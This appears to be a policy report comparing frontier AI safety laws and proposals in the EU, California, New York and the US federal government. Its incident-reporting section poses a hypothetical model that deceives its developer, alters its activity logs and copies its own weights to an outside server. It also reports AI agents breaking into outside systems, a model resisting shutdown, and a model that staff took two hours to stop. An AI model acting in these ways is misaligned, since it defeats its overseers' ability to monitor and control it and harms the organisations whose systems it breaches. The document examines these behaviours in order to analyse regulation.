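The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. The developer's revenue makes no difference. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against attack and theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

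Those duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, reports to the Commission's AI Office on each model, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

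The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

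### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

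SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject and then do what it said, but the law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. Any legal duty to reduce risk therefore comes from the company's own promises, and that duty is weak if the company promises little.

California's penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that could be penalized. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

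SB 53 gives whistleblowers more protection. It makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework, so an employee who reports a breach is reporting a violation of law. The act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and preserves other employees' rights under California's general whistleblower law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version drops the ban on deploying such models. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million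 and $3 million and adopts California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes beyond SB 53 in a few respects. Large developers must register with a new state office and pay a share of its costs, and the office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Developers must also report incidents much faster than SB 53 requires. But the act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

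| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁵ training calculations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California |
| Harms covered | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus others the developer identifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control | Same as California |
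| What the framework contains | Risk tiers, tests, safeguards and criteria for acceptable risk, to the code's standards | A description of the company's approach to ten subjects | The same ten subjects, "in detail" |
| Must the developer reduce risk? | Yes | Only as far as its framework promises | Only as far as its framework promises |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
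| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has passed a similar law. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, starting in 2028.

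### An incident the day before a release

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and plans to release a model on Tuesday 2 March 2027. At 9 a.m. on Monday, its staff discover that the model has been deceiving them. While doing routine programming inside the company, the model altered its activity logs and copied its own weights to an outside server. Nobody has been hurt.

New York's reporting deadline comes first, at 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The EU code allows five days, until Saturday, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. California allows 15 days from discovery, until 16 March. If the staff find that someone's life is in imminent danger, New York and California both require the company to tell a suitable authority,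 such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU deadline depends on the code applying to a model that is not yet on sale. The company should not count on an exemption, because the Commission treats the main training run as the start of a model's life.

In both states, the escape of the weights would not by itself require a report, because theft or copying of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company would have to report only if the model's deception of its monitors showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that considered the deception minor could conclude that it had nothing to report.

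Some of the worst incidents of summer 2026 may fall into this gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during hacking tests, after a configuration error left the test environments connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes both as the kind of incident that EU regulators want to prevent. Neither is known to have caused deaths or injuries. In California, a developer would probably have to report such a break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer.

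Whether the company can still release its model on Tuesday depends on which law applies. California and New York don't directly forbid the release, but the company would have to publish its transparency report by then and could not mislead readers about the risk. It would also have to follow its own framework, so the release would be a violation if the framework rules out releasing a model that evades monitoring.

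However, the company could change its framework on Monday night. Both states allow 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so customers could be using the model for weeks before anyone outside the company learned that it had dropped the rule. An attorney general might well challenge this, but neither law expressly prohibits it. The states could fix this by requiring companies to publish a weaker rule before it takes effect.

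Under the EU code, the company would have to reassess the model and release it only if the risk was acceptable by criteria the company had already set. It could not meet its separate legal duty to reduce systemic risk by rewriting those criteria overnight, and the AI Office could demand to see its reasoning.

### What the EU expects to find in a framework

The laws differ mostly in how much a framework must contain. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for an imaginary developer, with a key showing whether each provision comes from the EU rules, from SB 53 or from neither. METR drew mainly on the EU code. The table compares some of its provisions with SB 53.

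| Subject | What SB 53 requires the company to describe | What METR's template commits the company to |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses them | Tiers for every selected risk, with at least one beyond its models' present abilities, and estimates of when it will reach higher tiers |
| Testing | How it reviews its assessments before release or extensive internal use | Assessment from the start of training, and usually a full reassessment of its best released models every six months |
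| Outside evaluators | How it uses them | Access to the most capable versions, including their reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe |
| Decision to proceed | How it applies safeguards | Development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable |

Many of the frameworks that scored badly with SaferAI would need much more work to satisfy the EU code than to satisfy SB 53.

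SB 53 has influenced the template mostly on disclosure. METR's November 2025 version has a section on risk reports about internal use, which the August version lacked. Between the two versions, California passed SB 53, which requires regular summaries of internal risks.

The EU code still leaves the hardest choices to companies. In the August version of its template, METR warns that its risk tiers and the safeguards attached to them are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice". For hacking, METR suggests a tier for models that succeed half of the time at challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. A developer could choose a much higher threshold and defend it to the AI Office. METR also says that it does not believe its template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could copy the whole document and still operate dangerously.

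The public may also see less under the EU rules. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with limited redactions. Under the EU code, developers send the full documents to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce risk. The EU system therefore depends heavily on how well the AI Office reviews the documents it receives.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

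Under the state laws, a company can be fined for breaking any promise in its "frontier AI framework", so a cautious lawyer would put as few promises there as the law allows and leave the ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Nathan Calvin criticised for lacking binding provisions on internal models, points to this weakness in the laws.

The law would still apply in part to the voluntary policy. California and New York both prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could face a penalty, unless it had made the claim reasonably and in good faith. But it could drop a promise from that policy without giving the justification that the law requires for changes to the official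 framework.

So the charge is a fair criticism of the laws, though it doesn't show that Anthropic follows the weaker document in practice. Legislators could close the gap by treating every safety policy a company publishes as part of its legal framework, but some companies would then publish less.

### Early enforcement

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI had signed the EU code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatures committed most of the leading Western developers to the same outline for a framework, which the Seoul pledge had not set out in any detail.

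The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers to the requests for information are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself.

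It may struggle to do that often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), although a panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). That was in July, shortly before the Commission could penalise anyone for failing to report.

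California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October as part of his investigation into the break-in. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers to California's laws in general and does not mention SB 53. The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not yet public, because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. California has also passed two laws to set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

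New York is still building its oversight system. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

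Some legislators want a stronger law. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would fine repeat offenders up to $3 million a day and require yearly outside audits. A frontier developer would at least notice fines that large. Congress could still override the state laws before anyone learns how well they work.

### Europe's delays and simplifications

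The EU has also been loosening some of its AI rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, now called the AI Omnibus, as part of a drive to simplify digital regulation and make European companies more competitive. The final version postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

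The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. The delay affects a frontier model only when someone builds it into a high-risk system. The developer of a hiring tool based on Claude or GPT would have extra time to comply, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the underlying models.

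An earlier retreat affected frontier developers more directly. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The withdrawal left the EU's safety requirements for frontier models in place but removed one proposed way to make developers pay for harm that those requirements don't prevent.

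## How does US federal policy compare with a safety framework?

No federal law requires an American developer to write a safety framework, test a model for dangerous abilities, or stop training one that fails. Federal policy on frontier AI consists of executive orders, a plan addressed mostly to government agencies, a testing arrangement whose terms are secret, and a two-page accord with six companies. Until spring 2026, it aimed almost entirely at speed. Then some models became so good at hacking that the government began to intervene in individual releases.

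### The programme for speed

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. The order he signed three days later, printed in the Federal Register (2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. Where that took time, agencies had to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed. The new order did not replace the requirement to share test results. It gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

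The plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends more than 90 actions, many meant to clear obstacles. It calls for agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI, exempt many data centres from environmental reviews and offer federal land for them. It also recommends that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, drop legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation" and try to change past orders that rest on them. Under the plan, the government should also encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, while leaving each developer to decide whether to release one.

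Other parts of the plan address the risks of AI. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to improve evaluations, and would test frontier models for national security risks. For biosecurity, institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

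A supporter of the plan can point out that companies cannot easily provide better tests or DNA screening for themselves. Every capability threshold depends on the quality of its tests, so better tests would help all developers. DNA screening works whichever model an attacker has used, including a foreign or stolen one. The plan also opposes bureaucracy "at this early stage", which leaves room for rules later.

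The plan requires almost nothing of developers. A company could ignore the dangers of its models entirely without violating it. The plan sets no threshold at which anyone must act, and it supports open weights without requiring a model to pass any test before its developer releases the weights irreversibly. It justifies interpretability research mainly as a way to make AI usable in defence. The plan is a sound research agenda, but it doesn't replace the reporting requirement that Trump revoked.

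In November 2025 the president launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. Under it, the Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI can do research. The mission, too, sets no conditions for frontier developers.

The administration then tried to limit state AI laws, although its Action Plan had said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" ones and Congress had declined to override them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump tried to impose part of that ban by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible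 for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue and that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the White House's other requests as protecting children, keeping electricity costs down, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. None of these requests addresses the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

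### Models that could hack

The White House drafted an order on government testing of AI models in May, the month after Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. It invited AI executives to the signing, then cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China. On 2 June he signed a similar order that reduced the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30.

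The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. The director uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and can help officials select those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

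This arrangement suits the risk of hacking, because banks and power companies that get a model before criminals do can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It is much less suited to other dangers. Nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in a month, and a model may try to escape during training, long before its developer offers it to partners.

The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, including export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used those controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. De Mooy writes that customers discovered without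 warning that a government decision could cut off their access to a critical supplier.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for the first two weeks. By August, roughly 100 organisations had early access to models through the government's process, and officials had not published how they chose them. Early access helps an organisation protect itself and may also help it get ahead of its competitors.

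A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments. Sharing models with foreign governments matters for safety because the UK AI Security Institute found a hacking problem in OpenAI's Astra that OpenAI's own tests had not shown.

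Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy. The Action Plan had given CAISI a central role in developing the science of evaluation, but other researchers cannot build on results that CAISI doesn't publish.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls:

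- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

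The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later.

All six companies had already published safety frameworks, but many of those frameworks lack what the accord calls for, which is a board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. Such a committee would be a real improvement at any of those seven companies.

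However, the accord does not set a level of danger at which a company must add protections or stop. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had also joined. It also does not set a common way of testing or name a common auditor, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass audits that differ greatly in strictness. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually narrow the difference.

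### The comparison

The table compares the two main federal arrangements with the framework recommended in earlier sections. The Action Plan has no column because it funds research and assigns tasks to agencies but imposes no duties on developers.

| Element | A full framework | The June order and its secret framework | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research and loss of control, with a regular search for new dangers | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and alignment |
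| Published thresholds | Yes, set before testing | No; the NSA's director decides with classified benchmarks | None |
| Evaluation | During training, before internal use, before release and regularly afterwards | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Monitoring during training and use, by methods the company chooses |
| Required safeguards | Specified for each threshold, and tested | None made public | "Robust internal controls", without a standard |
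| Halting power | Stated conditions for stopping and for resuming | None in the order, though the government has used export controls to force a withdrawal | None |
| Outside checks | Evaluators with guaranteed access whom the developer does not choose | Government agencies | An independent auditor, with no common appointing body |
| Transparency | Public framework, risk reports and reasons for changes | Terms secret; officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" | Public text, but audit reports go to the board |
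| Appeal | Written reasons and review by someone independent | None set out, and the order creates no enforceable rights | No official decision to appeal against |

The two arrangements partly fill each other's gaps. Government testers have hacking expertise that few auditors can match, and the accord covers biological threats and alignment, which the order leaves out. But a developer could comply fully with both and still keep training a model that its own tests had shown to be extremely dangerous. If it stopped, it would be because of its own framework or because officials intervened under some other power.

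### Is this licensing without rules?

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. No published rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but since June any company that thinks about refusing a government request has had to consider what happened to Anthropic. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because they expect to be worse off if they resist. Major releases have continued, including Astra in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the process does not routinely block models. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for changes to either model before its release.

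"Licensing" is therefore too strong a word for what the government ordinarily does, but it fairly describes the government's leverage. In some ways the companies would be better off with real licences. A company applying for a licence knows what it has to show, and it can go to court if officials take the licence away without good reason. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and may have to defend the result before a judge. The public also loses out, because a licence would at least show that a model had met a known standard, while a completed 30-day review shows only that the government looked at the model.

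People who want more regulation and people who want less have both criticized the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it does "almost nothing" to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks such an open-ended order could give officials more control over AI, perhaps even over what models output. Both complaints could be true, because officials who can pressure a company for any reason may use that power for something other than safety and may fail to use it when a model is dangerous.

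There is still a reasonable case for the administration's approach. If the government published its hacking benchmarks, developers could train models to look harmless on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn what American testers can and cannot detect. Models also change faster than formal rules, so an agency might spend a year writing a threshold that a new training method makes irrelevant before it takes effect. Companies may be franker about a model's weaknesses if they know rivals and reporters will not read what they say. And a government worried about China has an obvious reason to avoid a permanent licensing office that could delay releases.

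These are good reasons to classify the tests and to let officials act quickly in an emergency, but not to hide the whole process. De Mooy proposes keeping only the technical findings secret. Each review would have to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. Each year the government would publish how many reviews there were, how long they took and how they ended.

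One part of De Mooy's proposal conflicts with a safety framework. If the government runs out of time, she would let the developer release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. A good framework has the opposite default, because a developer that cannot show that a model is safe enough should not go ahead. Her rule protects companies from officials who stall, which is a reasonable worry after June, but it could expose everyone else to a danger that the testers did not have time to understand. Release could be the default for most models, with a single extension, on published grounds, for a model that had already crossed a high hazard threshold.

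The government could adopt most of these improvements without new legislation. But a president cannot make testing compulsory by executive order unless an existing law gives him the power. The next president could also revoke the whole arrangement, as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so lasting duties would require an act of Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that it would also have given CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year for three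 years. In return, for the same three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models.

The draft's authors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but none of those had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

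The FRONTIER Act comes closer than any existing federal measure to a full framework. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place greater duties on larger companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer, with at least $1 billion of spending on AI and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. This would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few sales, which the revenue test in the state laws can miss. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $30 million for a violation lasting a month, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

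The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require "very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI and taken in more than $5 billion over the same period, to hire a private verification organisation licensed by the government. This is close to what Ball recommended, with a partial remedy for lenient verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, developers would still choose their verifiers, and revoking a licence after a disaster would be too late to prevent it.

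The act would also close the gap in the state laws on reporting escaped weights. Any unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. A loss of control would also count.

Its test of acceptable risk is its weakest part. A verifier would ask whether a developer's protections ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Suppose a model is likely to bring $500 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes easily, although most people would be appalled by that risk. The test allows more danger from more useful models. Congress could fix that by adding a limit on catastrophic risk that applies however large the benefits are.

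The act would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days and a final one for 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If the act had been law in June, the government could still have used export controls against Anthropic for other reasons, but not to bypass these procedures in a supposed emergency.

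Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act sooner. As introduced, the bill would let officials fine a developer for breaking the rules, but stop a model only once a catastrophe was imminent. That may be very late, since a model can cross a threshold months before anyone misuses it. An intermediate power, such as ordering a developer to fix a particular safeguard before the next stage of training, would help.

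### Should federal law override the states?

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It targeted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite with what she calls "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

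Companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate on 1 December that states may define AI products differently and that the cost of complying with every state's rules would fall hardest on small businesses. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

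These arguments have some force when applied to laws on hiring software or chatbots, but they are weak when applied to frontier safety laws. Small businesses do not train frontier models, and California's and New York's laws are so similar that a company that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the other.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah on the same panel, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes broad preemption, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said of a three-year freeze on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts.

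A single national standard for frontier models eventually makes sense, because a model released in one state is available in all of them. But if Congress overrode state laws now, it would replace existing duties with regulations that a new office would have 180 days to write and might write badly. A federal minimum that left state laws in place would avoid that risk at a modest cost to a few very large companies. Congress could turn it into a single standard later, once federal regulators had shown that they could find problems and make developers fix them.

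### Other bills

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys many of the other proposals. The table lists the ones that would most directly add to a safety framework.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Reports to the Commerce Department within seven days; notice to Congress of the gravest within 48 hours |
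| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | A shutdown switch in advanced models, controlled by the developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | A shutdown capability that the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use |
| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Testing and verification led by the federal standards institute; a ban on software that defeats safety controls |
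| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | A right to sue over hacking by AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A ban on releasing superintelligent AI, and a pause in advanced development until a new safety agency exists |

Moran's bill would probably add the most for the least burden. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what developers would have to report, including models that resist shutdown and evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful ones. The government would hear about some dangerous abilities before they cause an incident, but it couldn't do anything about them without a further law.

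The shutdown bills are of limited use, because a developer can already stop a model on its own computers and no switch can stop a copy that someone has stolen or downloaded. The problem at OpenAI in September was that staff took more than two hours to stop the model after the alarm. A legal duty to test the shutdown procedure regularly, and to use it within a set time, would address that delay better. Lieu's bill would at least settle who can give the order if a company hesitates.

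Kennedy tried to move his bill quickly through the Senate in September by asking for unanimous consent to advance it, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead (Anews, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft that would preempt state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a safety bill from Warner.

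Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, but with 56 Senate seats they will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. They will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. In early December, the Associated Press found no consensus on what a final law should include or whether it should override state laws. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, but Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hold the industry back in its competition with other countries.

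## Do competition and the benefits of AI justify moving fast?

Trump's resistance to restrictions has a serious argument behind it, and one can accept the argument without thinking AI harmless. It has four premises:

- A rival country that led in AI would be more dangerous than a hasty United States.
- Delay costs lives and income, because AI could speed up medicine and economic growth.
- Early rules are badly aimed and favour companies that are already large.
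- Restraint by one country doesn't lower the total risk, because others carry on.

All four are at least partly true. But they support different policies, and many of those policies are compatible with a strict safety framework.

### How far behind is China?

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that winning the race would keep the United States "the dominant power in the world in the 21st century", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. In *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, fears that the Chinese Communist Party's values will otherwise define the century. Amodei wants slower progress, but he too has warned that China's authoritarian government could abuse AI.

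The urgency of this premise depends on the size of the US lead. Epoch AI, a research group, found that US developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In May CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested two. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, which makes its figure more credible. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one.

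The US lead seemed to vanish in July, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. One independent index ranked K3 third in the world, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 was also much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

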